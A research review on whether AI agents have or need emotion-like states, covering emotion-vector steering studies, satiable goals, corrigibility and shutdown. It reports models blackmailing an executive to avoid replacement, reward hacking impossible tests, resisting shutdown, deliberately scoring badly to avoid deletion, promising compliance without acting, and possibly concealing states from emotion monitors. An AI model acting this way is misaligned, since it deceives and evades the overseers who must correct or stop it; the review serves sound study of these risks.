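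These results refute one version of the claim that an agent needs affect to be capable. Engineers evidently do not have to build affect into a machine for it to do research-level mathematics or professional programming.

A defender of the claim could reply that a capable agent also has to be reliable. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Nothing in the exam connects this unreliability to missing affect. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and a model can misread a picture for many reasons.

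A better reply is that affect may have arisen in training even though nobody designed it. The models would then not be counterexamples, and the only way to find out whether it did is to examine their internal workings.

Theorem proving does not refute the other four claims. A model that proves theorems still has to prefer some steps to others, so the truism about preferences holds. Proofs do not test whether affect saves computation or helps a machine deal with people. Of the four, these models are best suited to testing the by-product claim, that capable agents will be able to enter emotion-like states that nobody planned.

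### Finding an emotion vector

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that later layers use to predict the next token. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and look for directions in that space that correspond to concepts.

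Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for emotions in this way in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their method, which the company published in April, had four steps:

1. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". The stories had to convey the emotion without naming it.
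2. The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations for each emotion, starting at the 50th token, when the emotion should be clear.
3. They subtracted the average across all the emotions, which left what was distinctive about each one.
4. They took out the main patterns that also appear in emotionally neutral dialogues.

The third step can be written as

desperate vector = average activity in desperate stories − average activity across all emotions

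Suppose a layer had only two numbers, which averaged 5 and 2 in the desperate stories and 1 and 2 across all emotions. The vector would be the difference, (4, 0), so only the first number would indicate desperation. The researchers measure desperation in a new text by checking how far the model's activity extends in that direction. They steer the model by adding the vector to its activity while it runs. A strength of 0.05 means the added vector is 5% as long as the model's typical activity.

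The vectors respond to what a text means as well as to its emotional words. In one test, a user reported taking the painkiller Tylenol for back pain. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, reports that as the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model replied and the "calm" vector became less active. In another version, the user felt great and asked for more. The "terrified" vector was still more active after 8,000 milligrams than after 1,000, but only in the later layers, where the model had combined the number with the rest of the message. This resembles appraisal, since the response depended on what the situation meant and not on the mood the user expressed.

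The direction along which the vectors differ most correlates at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, and the direction along which they differ second most correlates at 0.66 with ratings of arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues did not find this surprising, because even simple statistics of word use contain similar patterns.

### What steering changes

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the vectors affect choices by writing descriptions of 64 activities and asking the model to choose between them in pairs. They converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are used in chess to rank players by their wins and losses. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374 and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Ratings tended to be higher for activities that activated the "blissful" vector and lower for those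 that activated the "hostile" vector.

The researchers then steered the model with one vector at a time while it read half of the activities. "Blissful" raised the ratings of those activities by an average of 212 points, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, this means the model would choose a steered activity over one that had been rated equally about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 vectors, those that best predicted the model's preferences also changed them most.

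This shows that the vectors can influence choice, but not that they put the model in a good or bad mood. The steering acted on the words describing each activity, so it may have made the activity itself look hostile. Its strength, 0.5, was also ten times what was enough to change the model's behaviour in the next two tests.

In the first of these, the model played Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the released version too often recognises that the situation is a test.

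The second test set programming tasks that no honest solution could pass. In one, the model had to add up long lists of numbers faster than the computer allowed. The numbers in the test lists happened to rise in equal steps, so a formula could give their sums immediately. A program that checked ten numbers and then used the formula would pass the tests but give wrong answers for many other lists. Exploiting a test like this is called reward hacking. At a strength of 0.05, steering had these effects:

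| Steering | Runs with blackmail | Runs with cheating on the adding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven such programming tasks, the cheating rate rose from about 5% to 70% as steering went from strongly against "desperate" to strongly towards it. The rate fell from about 65% to 10% when steering changed in the same way for "calm".

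Other vectors had less obvious effects. Both "happy" and "sad" reduced blackmail, so valence alone cannot explain the results. A little anger increased blackmail, but with a lot of anger the model told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage. Making the model less nervous also increased blackmail, and its reasoning showed fewer moral reservations. One would expect these differences if the vectors carry something close to the ordinary meanings of the emotion words.

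Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with users who were wrong. For example, when a user believed that their paintings predicted the future, the unsteered model politely explained how coincidences can mislead people, but with strong "loving" steering it encouraged the belief. Steering away from these emotions reduced sycophancy but made the model harsher.

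Even with the added desperation, the model's reasoning on the adding task could look calm and methodical as it arrived at the cheat. Taking away calm, by contrast, produced outbursts in capital letters.

### Emotion vectors in other models

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the first part of Anthropic's work using Google's Gemma 2 27B, a base model trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. The model's main emotion axis correlated at 0.72 with human ratings of valence, a little below Claude's 0.81. The correlation for arousal was almost the same as Claude's, but it appeared only in late layers and only when all 171 emotions were included, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated. The replication did not include steering.

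*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering changed the behaviour of much smaller models, with as few as 124 million parameters. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), steering towards joy produced fluent, joyful text, but steering towards anger produced mostly garbled swearing. The garbled text may mean that steering broke the model rather than making it angry, so it matters that Claude could still plan under moderate steering.

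Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, looked for the parts of a model that produce emotional expression. They prompted the small open model Llama 3.2 3B to react to everyday events with anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise or disgust. Switching off the two to four neurons per layer that contributed most to an emotion sharply weakened it inside the model, and switching off as many as 128 weakened it little further. Attention heads, which fetch information from earlier tokens, showed the same pattern. Adjusting the most important neurons and heads directly made the model express the intended emotion in 99.65% of test cases, without a prompt asking for it. Adding an emotion vector worked in 91.22%.

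*Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) found that open models represent emotion in a space with few dimensions. Hollowell describes this space as stable across datasets, languages and families of models. Models other than Claude therefore also have emotion representations, although the evidence that these representations drive complicated decisions such as blackmail comes mostly from Claude.

Follow-up work has studied cheating most closely. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, suspected that models, like people, cheat when a task is going badly. They had three open models write stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, without emotional words or examples of reward hacking, and used the difference between the two sets as a "task badness" vector. On one programming task with contradictory tests, Qwen3.6-27B cheated in 97% of runs. Subtracting the task badness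 vector at a strength of 0.25 reduced this to 39%, a larger drop than from subtracting a desperation vector.

Part of what looks like desperation may therefore reflect how the work is going. But when the researchers split the vector in two, the half related to mood had the strongest effect. The pattern also varied between models. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, task badness was about as high in runs that failed honestly as in runs that cheated.

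### Whether the vectors are emotions or concepts

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (June 2026) dispute the term "functional emotions" in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*. They argue that an emotion has to interpret a situation flexibly and reorganise the rest of the system in response, but they do not insist on a body, a face or conscious feeling. When a person is frightened, for example, their attention narrows, they decide faster, they recall threats more readily and they become readier to flee, and these changes last for a while. Goldenberg and Gross think Claude partly meets the first requirement but see no good evidence that it meets the second.

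They also object to the consistency of the vectors. In people, the same emotion produces different patterns of brain activity on different occasions, so a single, reliable "fear" vector looks to them more like a learned concept than an emotion.

This objection has two weaknesses. Averaging the model's activity over 1,200 stories gives a single direction for fear however much that activity varies from story to story, so the vector does not show that every instance of fear is alike. Goldenberg and Gross also accept that an emotion can take any physical form, and if so, it is unclear why a machine's emotions would have to vary as a brain's do.

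There is better evidence that the vectors represent emotion concepts. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the model uses the same representations for the emotions of its own character, the user and people in stories. It distinguishes the current speaker's emotions from the other speaker's, but has no special representation of its own. The philosopher Iwan Williams, in *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), calls the missing feature "mineness". An actor playing a character in pain has to keep track of that pain, which is different from being in pain.

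S.M., the patient without a working amygdala, had a concept of fear, but it did not stop her from handling snakes. In Claude, the concept of desperation does change the assistant's behavior. It therefore serves some of the functions of an emotion, even if it belongs to the assistant no more than to a character in a story.

How much of that work it does depends on the second requirement. As Goldenberg and Gross point out, the network's structure is fixed on every pass, but a model calculates from its current activity how much weight to give each earlier token. A vector added in a middle layer can therefore change what later layers attend to. The steering experiments did not address whether the "afraid" vector narrows attention to threats, as fear does in people.

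There is some evidence that steering emotion representations affects how soon a model acts. A model does the same amount of calculation for each token, but it can write more or fewer tokens before acting. When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues added task badness, Qwen gave up on honest solutions sooner and cheated. When they subtracted a moderate amount, it often kept submitting honest attempts until it reached the limit. The steering changed how long Qwen persisted, but in both cases it still identified the contradiction between the tests.

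Motivation is harder to judge. Williams argues that the main studies show emotion-like states affecting behaviour in many ways, but barely test the most characteristic effect, that pleasant states make an agent seek more of something and unpleasant ones make it seek less. A month later, Berg and Kaiser (2026) reported such a test in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*. They steered the open model OLMo-2-32B in a pleasant, unpleasant or random direction, told it only that an "adjustment" was active, and gave it a tool to clear the adjustment. The model used the tool on about 35% of turns under strong unpleasant steering, 7% under random steering and 4% to 5% under pleasant steering.

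Although OLMo had something like a motive to escape unpleasant states, it had no clear motive to seek pleasant ones. When given a tool that would apply the strongest pleasant steering, it used the tool at the first opportunity in 13.5% of conversations, not reliably more than the 10% in conversations without prior steering. These results answer part of the objection, but nobody has shown one emotion changing attention, speed, memory and motivation together, which is what Goldenberg and Gross ask for.

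### Whether a model has a lasting state

Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude's emotion vectors follow whatever is relevant to the next few words, so they track a character's grief while the model writes a story and may return to the assistant's reactions afterwards. The study found no persistent activity like the sadness of a person who has had terrible news, which lasts even while they read a cheerful sentence.

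The researchers also trained a detector to recognise emotions that a speaker was hiding or not expressing. On new dialogues of the kinds it was trained on, it chose the right one of 15 emotions between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents it responded only weakly, and mostly to passages with no obvious emotion, so it had probably learned quirks of its training examples.

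However, a model has another way to carry a state forward. Everything it writes becomes part of the text it reads next. It also stores the results of its earlier calculations in a key–value cache and uses them to process each new token. A state from 20 turns ago can therefore affect the current turn without staying active in between.

In Qwen's programming runs, task badness rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the size of the model's total activity over the ten turns before the model first tampered with the tests. It peaked just afterwards and fell to 0.8% by the end of the run. In runs where the model never cheated, task badness was still at 5.6% at the end. This time course looks much like an episode of emotion, with mounting pressure followed by relief. But the number of failed tests in the transcript was growing too, so the model could simply have been working out from scratch on each turn how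 badly things were going.

Berg and Kaiser separated the effect of the text from that of the model's stored calculations. They had a model write passages about two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", without steering. The model then processed the same passages again while the researchers steered it in a pleasant or unpleasant direction during the text about one zone. They switched the steering off and asked the model to choose where to continue. Pleasant steering made it favour the steered zone and unpleasant steering made it favour the other, even though the text was identical. The effect was robust in five of seven open models.

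This is good evidence that a state can leave a hidden trace and influence a later choice. The trace does not seem to be a mood, because it was attached to one zone. It may not be a memory of the model's own state either, because in the three models tested, steering had almost exactly the same effect on the choice when the passages described a visit by someone called Maya. The model probably stored something closer to "that zone is good" than to "I felt good there".

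The experiment also depended on researchers adding something that was not in the text. In ordinary use, the stored calculations come entirely from the text, so feeding the same transcript to the same model would recreate them. A model that reads its own earlier words therefore has a lasting state in a limited sense. The state can outlast the event that caused it, as Adolphs requires of an emotion, but it disappears if someone deletes the transcript. Human sadness does not depend on a transcript in this way, but the difference may not matter much for predicting what the model will do in a long conversation.

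### Functional emotion without character

In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare (2026) accepts that language models have a limited form of functional emotion but argues that they lack character. Zare takes this idea of character from Aristotle, who saw courage as a settled disposition to feel the right amount of fear in many different situations and to act well, not just an occasional brave response.

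Zare thinks a machine would need three further things to have a character, good or bad:

- Some of its internal variables must affect whether it can keep working. A model can ignore a sentence about a low battery, but a robot cannot ignore an empty one.
- Its past has to change how it evaluates things now. A saved log of old conversations is not enough if the model only looks facts up in it.
- It needs a model of itself that connects this history to lasting values.

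A chatbot can produce a grateful reply from the current conversation, but it usually has no lasting sense of owing anything. Shame requires more, because it concerns a self with a past and a reputation to lose. Machines with the vulnerable bodies that Man and Damasio propose could still lack both a lasting sense of debt and a self of this kind.

As evidence that models' values are unstable, Zare cites work by Kovač and colleagues, who found that the values models express become less consistent as conversations get longer. Anthropic's results also suggest instability, since adding a vector only 5% as long as the model's usual activity more than tripled the rate of blackmail. But this inference is a little unfair to the model, since we do not conclude that people never had a character when drugs or exhaustion change how they behave.

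Zare does not claim to have proved that every possible machine would need all three conditions. The argument is most useful as a warning that emotion-like representations alone do not make behaviour stable. It is less relevant to competence, since a system that works on one proof for three days has to keep track of the proof but need not be courageous or capable of shame.

### Needed for competence or inherited from human text

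Zare also concedes that a simpler explanation fits the evidence. Human writing is full of information about how fear, anger and joy relate to each other and to what people do. A model that learns to predict this writing may pick up those relations without having any emotions of its own.

There is strong evidence that models inherit emotion vectors from pretraining, since Gemma had them before it was trained as an assistant. Much of their arrangement was already present in its token embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent each token before the model considers the context. Hollowell found a correlation of 0.48 with human valence ratings even in these embeddings. Learning to predict text could plausibly produce such vectors, because an angry customer writes differently from a satisfied one.

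Later training changes how a model uses the emotion concepts it has already learned. In Sonnet 4.5, it made "gloomy" and "reflective" more active and "enthusiastic" less active. Berg and Kaiser examined OLMo at four stages of training and found almost no hidden effect of valence on choice in the base model. The effect emerged mainly during direct preference optimisation, a stage in which a model learns from pairs of answers to produce the preferred one. The valence direction hardly changed, so the training seems to have connected an existing concept to the model's choices.

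An inherited representation could still become necessary, just as a person can come to depend on a habit copied from someone else. The way to find out is to remove it, which researchers usually do by subtracting the part of the model's activity that lies along the emotion directions:

new activity = activity − part along the emotion directions

Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, removed emotion representations from two small Qwen models classifying tweets as positive or negative. Because any large enough change to a model's activity can do damage, they compared this with removing random directions, matching the size of the change. Removing emotion reduced accuracy by 2.39 percentage points more than removing random directions in the smaller model and 1.10 points more in the larger one. On film reviews, the extra losses were only 0.66 and 0.57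 points, which could have been due to chance.

Two other studies found larger losses. In *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026), removing a single valence direction lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy at judging sentiment by 37.2 points, while removing random directions lowered accuracy by less than one point in each of the three models tested. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) removed emotion directions from a model that recognises emotions in pictures. The model's accuracy fell from 99.3% to 81.4% on one set of images and from 98.6% to 78.1% on another.

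All these tasks are about emotion, so the results have the same limitation as those of the emotional memory network that Li and colleagues describe. There seems to be no published test of whether removing a model's emotion vectors makes it worse at mathematics or programming.

Steering cannot replace such a test. Williams describes an experiment in which Gilg and colleagues found a direction that tracks how much a model prefers a task. Amplifying it could make Gemma-3-27B choose a task it would otherwise have rejected, but removing it left the model's ordinary choices almost unchanged. Amplifying a representation can evidently change a model's decision even when the model does not need that representation to make its choices.

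Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues came closest to a test on practical work. When they doubled the amount of task badness they subtracted, to a strength of 0.5, Qwen stopped cheating altogether, but in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that its program had passed, even just after a failure message. Its general abilities also began to decline. An agent clearly needs to register failure, but subtracting this much also pushes the model towards "going well" instead of only removing the signal. An ordinary prediction error can also register failure, so the result supports a need only for affect in its widest sense.

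*TEMPER* (2026) found that models reasoned less accurately when quantitative problems were rewritten in emotional language. The emotional versions also changed the models' internal activity three to four times as much as neutral rewordings did. These results don't support the idea that more emotional processing makes a model better at mathematics, though they also don't show that the emotion vectors caused the mistakes.

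The evidence so far favours the by-product claim. These representations arose from predicting human text, not by design, and they affect what models do. The evidence does not show that models need them to prove theorems or write software.

A direct test would remove the emotion directions while a model worked on mathematics and programming, and compare any drop in its scores with the drop from removing random directions that affect its activity equally. The researchers would also have to check that the emotion information was gone. The picture model still recognised about four in five emotions after the removal, so an unchanged mathematics score might only mean that the information survived elsewhere in the model. A lower score might not show that the model needs emotion, because a direction like "desperate" may also carry information about whether the work is failing.

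Training a model on text with very little emotion in it would avoid some of these problems but cost much more. If that model proved theorems as well as comparable models and had no similar vectors, it would be the clear counterexample the debate has lacked, at least for mathematics. If it did worse, the missing emotion would be only one possible explanation, because removing novels, letters and arguments from the training text removes much else besides emotion.

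## Whether affect makes an artificial agent easier or harder to control

An agent with needs may keep working for longer, but the people responsible for it also have to be able to control it, which means being able to predict its behaviour, correct it and stop it. An agent can meet one of these conditions and fail another. For example, a program that collected paper clips without limit would be easy to predict, but people might not be able to stop it.

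In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues called for "corrigible" agents, which do not deceive people and which preserve and repair safety measures such as off switches. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) focuses on a narrower requirement, that in specified circumstances the agent should shut down on request and should not try to prevent the request. An agent that met only the first condition could obey every order to stop while preventing people from giving one.

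### Goals that can be satisfied

An agent with a homeostatic need has a reason to stop when it has enough. Suppose one agent earns a point for every battery it collects, while another does best with ten:

unlimited reward = batteries

satiable reward = 10 − |batteries − 10|

| Batteries | Unlimited reward | Satiable reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | −80 |

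Both agents have ten batteries and could take 90 more from a hospital. Their designers have set a penalty of 20 points for doing so. The unlimited agent would still gain 70 points, so it takes the batteries. The satiable agent would lose 90 points even without the penalty, so it leaves them. To deter the unlimited agent, the designers would have to set a penalty larger than anything it could ever gain by stealing.

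An agent with a satiable goal can still have reasons to keep acting after it seems to have reached that goal. If there is a 1% chance that it has miscounted and is five batteries short, its expected reward is 9.95 out of 10, so it could gain up to 0.05 by recounting or guarding its supply. A small penalty for further action would outweigh that gain. Recurring needs are a bigger problem, because an agent that uses up a battery every day and plans years ahead has a reason to secure its supply, even if it never needs more than ten at once.

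Real agents also have several goals. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) calls balancing them a basic competence of all animals but a weakness of AI systems, whose designers usually combine the goals into one score. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models could balance goals better when they saw a separate score for each one. They gave two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, ten attempts of 100 steps at each task.

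In one task, each model had to keep a single level near 100 while random changes pushed it up and down. The model earned a point for each unit it consumed, but if the level was more than ten units from the target, the model lost ten points for every unit of the distance. Both models mostly managed this. When they had to control two independent levels, they often behaved sensibly for dozens of steps and then drove one level far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini was adding 325 units at a time by step 99, and the level was 10,984 units above its target. On that step, the model earned 325 points for consumption and lost 109,840 for the distance from the target.

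Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have copied their own recent actions or fallen back on a tendency to maximise. They identified the failures by reading the logs and did not report how often each kind occurred. Current models are also far more capable than the two they tested. The models received the limits only in a prompt, so the experiment shows that describing a satiable goal to a model may not be enough, but it does not test an agent that learned from such a goal.

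Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, did train agents this way. The agents had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a simulated building. They earned reward for finishing and, as in Keramati and Gutkin's formula, for relieving their needs, which were to explore, pick things up and open doors. Each of the three needs started at 0.5 and the drive was the sum of their squares, so an agent could earn at most 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 from relief per attempt.

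Metoyer then gave the agents an action that reset all their needs to zero. Relief was limited, and the best plan was to use the reset once or twice and still finish the task, which earned a total of at least 1.46 in the buildings tested. But only 2 of 80 training runs produced an agent that reliably solved the task, compared with 71 of 80 without the reset. The failed agents kept their needs low and wandered almost at random, earning about 0.7.

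In one version of the task, agents with no needs succeeded in 11 of 20 runs, while agents that had needs and could reset them without penalty succeeded in only 1. Deducting 0.1 points per reset raised the second group's successes to 20, but deducting 0.01 raised them only to 3. The limit on reward kept the agents from gaining much by resetting their needs, but it did not keep them working. An idle agent is usually safer for the people in charge than one that takes batteries from a hospital, and in this case a small penalty corrected the idleness.

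### Signals that people can read

People can correct an agent more easily if they know what is happening inside it. Someone teaching a robot sees only its behaviour, and a robot that is learning quickly can look as if it is learning nothing. *Grounding Insight* analysed 816 statements by people who had watched simulated robots learn. Some observers mistook exploration for random movement, and others thought a robot had forgotten everything because it made another mistake. A teacher who misreads a robot in either way may interrupt it when it is making good progress.

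The proposed remedy is a signal named after the "aha" moment, which uses the prediction errors of reinforcement learning:

insight = average size of the last five prediction errors

Insight is the average size of the errors, whether positive or negative. If the delivery robot's errors were 2.2, −1.4, 0, 0 and 0.4, its insight would be 4.0 / 5 = 0.8. In a simulated room, a cleaning robot earned reward for removing dirt and lost reward for breaking vases. Its insight rose early in training, before its results visibly improved, and fell as it mastered the room. Insight stayed high at the vases because the robot learned to avoid them and so had few chances to get used to hitting one.

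If a robot signalled low insight while behaving badly, its teacher would know that it needed help. But the signal is the same for a pleasant surprise and an equally large disappointment, and nobody has yet tested whether it helps human teachers. A graph of the errors would contain the same information, so an affective signal is worth adding only if people understand it faster. *Grounding Insight* warns that people may trust a robot too much if it appears to have emotions, and that such signals could manipulate them into giving it more feedback.

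Agents can also describe their states in words. In *Emotional Plants*, Vekić, Salah and Akdag (2026) equipped potted plants with sensors and had a language model speak for them. They tested six designs on sensor data from earlier use. The emotional designs tracked pleasure, arousal and dominance (the sense of being in control) as three numbers. Agents that appraised a situation both before and after composing a reply had steadier states than those that appraised it only once. But across 3,443 replies, the tone of the agents' writing matched the three numbers only moderately well.

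A program produced the three numbers by classifying the emotion in the text and combining it with the effects of earlier events, so a cheerful reply could follow a series of gloomy ones without meaning that the plants were hiding their emotions. An operator would do better to read the numbers directly, but they describe a state that the engineers added alongside the language model, and the operator may learn little from them about the model's own calculations.

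Sofroniew and colleagues suggest monitoring emotion vectors, which come from a model's internal calculations, while the model is in use. A surge of desperation or anger could then trigger extra checks, alert a person or prompt an attempt to calm the model. Such monitoring might catch problems that don't show in a transcript, since steering Claude towards desperation could make it cheat while its written reasoning remained calm.

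False alarms would be common because the vectors also respond to other people's emotions. In the same study, a user's message about being evicted activated the "desperate" vector. Suppose that 100 in every million conversations involve misconduct, and the alarm goes off in 90 of those and in 2% of the rest. It would then go off about 20,000 times, and only about one in 220 alarms would be correct. This might be acceptable if each alarm triggered a quick automatic check, but not if a person had to investigate every one. The monitor would also miss misconduct that involves no desperation. For example, making Claude less nervous increased blackmail.

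A developer who sees signs of distress in a model might train it not to express distress. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that the model might keep its negative representations and learn to conceal them, a habit that could spread to other kinds of secrecy or dishonesty, though they have not tested this. For the same reason, it would be risky to reward a model for keeping the monitor's readings low, because it might learn to misbehave without activating the vectors that the monitor measures. Sofroniew and colleagues also worry that a model without any negative representations might fail to respond to something truly alarming. They suggest including more examples of healthy emotional regulation in the text that models first learn from.

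### From vulnerability to care

A readable agent could still be indifferent to people. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, argue that agents could come to care about others because they share the vulnerability of living things. Damasio is one of the paper's authors. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent with a physical body can suffer damage that makes it harder to look after itself.
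2. Unless it makes an effort, it drifts towards a state from which it cannot recover.
3. To survive for long in an unpredictable world, it must keep its options open.
4. Other agents can increase or reduce its options, and cooperation usually leaves everyone with more.
5. The agent therefore comes to protect other agents' ability to act, and may start to treat reliable partners as part of itself.

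Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next. In the simplest case, it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can choose between. A robot that can reach any of eight rooms has an empowerment of log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and one that can do nothing has log₂ 1 = 0 bits. An agent that tries to keep its empowerment high has a reason to avoid irreversible actions, which Christov-Moore and colleagues consider the most dangerous kind of action a powerful AI system can take.

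It is less certain that an agent that needs others will protect them. Suppose a robot can choose between eight outcomes alone and 32 with a technician's help. The technician adds two bits, so the robot has a reason to keep them safe. But if the robot learns to repair itself, the technician may add nothing. And if both need the last working generator during a storm, protecting the technician may mean the robot does not survive.

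Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that agents may restrict each other when they see one agent's gain as another's loss, but argue that this is often a mistake in the long run because it leaves them all with fewer options and more vulnerable. That is plausible for agents of similar strength. *In Trust We Survive* (2026) reports that agents rewarded only for the resources they collected themselves clashed over them much less after learning with a trust mechanism. An agent far stronger than people that no longer needed them would have much less reason to cooperate. Even an agent that did need them might protect only their usefulness, as a farmer keeps cows healthy but decides when to slaughter them.

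The agent's interests conflict with people's over the off switch. Giving people more options includes letting them switch the agent off permanently, which would reduce its empowerment to zero. The argument therefore gives the agent a reason to protect people's ability to repair it, but not their ability to switch it off permanently.

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) tested whether agents with needs would learn to help each other. In the simplest experiment, one agent controlled all the food and could either eat it or pass it to a partner that could not act. Each agent's energy was either high or low, and high energy had a 10% chance of becoming low at each step without food.

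Agents that served only their own needs rarely shared, and letting them see when the partner was hungry made little difference. They learned to share only when Yoshida and Man added the partner's drive to theirs at half weight:

drive = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive

Low energy produces a drive of about 3.00 and high energy a drive of about 0.05. When the agent has high energy and its partner has low energy, eating gives a combined drive of 0.05 + 0.5 × 3.00 = 1.55, where 0.5 is the weight on the partner's drive. Passing the food gives an average of about 0.37, including the 10% chance that the agent's own energy drops, so the agent shares. Looking only one step ahead, sharing is better whenever the weight exceeds 0.1. Below that, the agent eats even though its energy is already high.

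The agent in this experiment gained nothing from keeping its partner alive, so the result does not test whether dependence leads to care. A later experiment came closer to testing this. Both agents could move and find food, but an accident could leave either unable to move until the other fed it. Agents without the shared drive still did not learn to help. However, each agent had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, and with a discount factor of 0.99, a benefit 500 steps away counted for less than 1% of its value. Agents that planned much further ahead might have found helping worthwhile.

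Christov-Moore and colleagues cite the finding that care appeared only when agents shared a drive, and conclude that including others in the homeostatic self seems to help care emerge. But the agents included others because the experimenters wrote the partner's needs into the formula, not because the agents were vulnerable.

### A reason to resist being switched off

An agent with a stake in its own survival has a reason to resist being switched off, but an agent without needs can have one too. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead". In this example, survival is only a means of fetching coffee, so the robot loses this reason to stay on once it has delivered the cup. If it also valued survival for its own sake, it would still have a reason to stay on after finishing all its tasks.

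How much reason an agent has to resist shutdown depends partly on how designers score it. Under Keramati and Gutkin's formula, an agent's future rewards can never total more than its present drive. If shutdown only ends its rewards, an agent with a drive of 0 loses nothing. An agent with a drive of 36 could still earn up to 36 points, so it has a reason to delay shutdown until it has eaten. Designers may also penalize the agent for running out of power. It might then learn to avoid an operator's off switch as well as an empty battery, because both shut it down.

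*The Law of Stop* (2026) discusses three theorems by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which show that agents meeting fairly modest conditions will often try to prevent or cause a shutdown button being pressed, even if they have to sacrifice something to do so. Patience can strengthen that incentive. This complicates Christov-Moore and colleagues' argument for care, which also depends on patience because the benefits of protecting others may take a long time to arrive.

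Persistence creates a similar problem. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) points out that an agent is useless for a long project if it gives up at every setback. But if it treats everything in its way as an obstacle to overcome, it may treat an order to stop as one too.

Language models sometimes resist decisions about themselves even though their designers have given them no bodily needs. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as agents with simulated software tools. In each of 142 scenarios, a simulated person left the agent to carry out a decision about itself, such as shutting down, giving up access to something or handing its work to a replacement. The agents tried to prevent, delay or reverse the outcome in 26.4% of runs. The rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

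The agents' behavior varied with the threat they faced. In one set of scenarios, agents blocked the outcome in 24% of runs when they faced permanent deletion and in 12% when they faced restrictions. In a separate test, agents deliberately gave wrong answers in 24% of runs when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5% when the score had no such consequence.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the incentive to resist to the agent's objective rather than a survival instinct, though they do not claim to know the models' motives. When agents faced restrictions instead of deletion, the share of runs in which they cited their own fate fell from 10% to 3%, but the share in which they cited the task stayed at 12%. Designing an agent without needs would therefore not remove every reason it might have to resist, but giving it needs could strengthen a reason that some models already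 seem to act on.

The study also shows why operators should not rely on an agent's own reports. In 35% of the runs with self-preservation, the agent promised to carry out the decision but never did. Some other cases are less worrying than they sound. Claude Haiku 5.5 often handed the decision back to the person. The study counted this as delay because the person had delegated the decision, but asking again can be reasonable.

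Needs might make an agent behave worse in other ways. Steering Claude towards desperation increased both blackmail and cheating, and an agent with needs would sometimes face severe shortages. Nobody has shown that a shortage signal has the same effects as a language model's "desperate" vector, but designers would still have to check how such an agent behaves when it is close to failure, as well as when its needs are met.

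### Combining needs with empathy

Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent motivated to survive might resist shutdown or correction. They argue that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable agent may accept correction more readily because it shares people's priorities. They report no experiment comparing the two kinds of agent.

The University of Southern California's Dornsife College makes a similar case by comparing AI to sociopaths. It argues that sociopaths feel little concern for others but fear consequences for themselves, while AI has neither restraint. Fear of consequences might restrain an agent that people can punish, but it would also give the agent a reason to avoid punishment by escaping their control.

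Empathy is a better safeguard than fear, since Yoshida and Man's agents started to help their partner once its needs became partly their own. But the agents also had to know what their partner needed. In further experiments, they learned how their own internal states produced outward expressions, then used this knowledge to interpret their partner's. In one environment, agents that saw and shared their partner's needs kept the pair alive for an average of about 2,600 steps with this training, compared with 1,100 without it. The method relied on both agents expressing their needs in the same way, so a robot could not use it to learn to read human faces from the signs of its own low battery.

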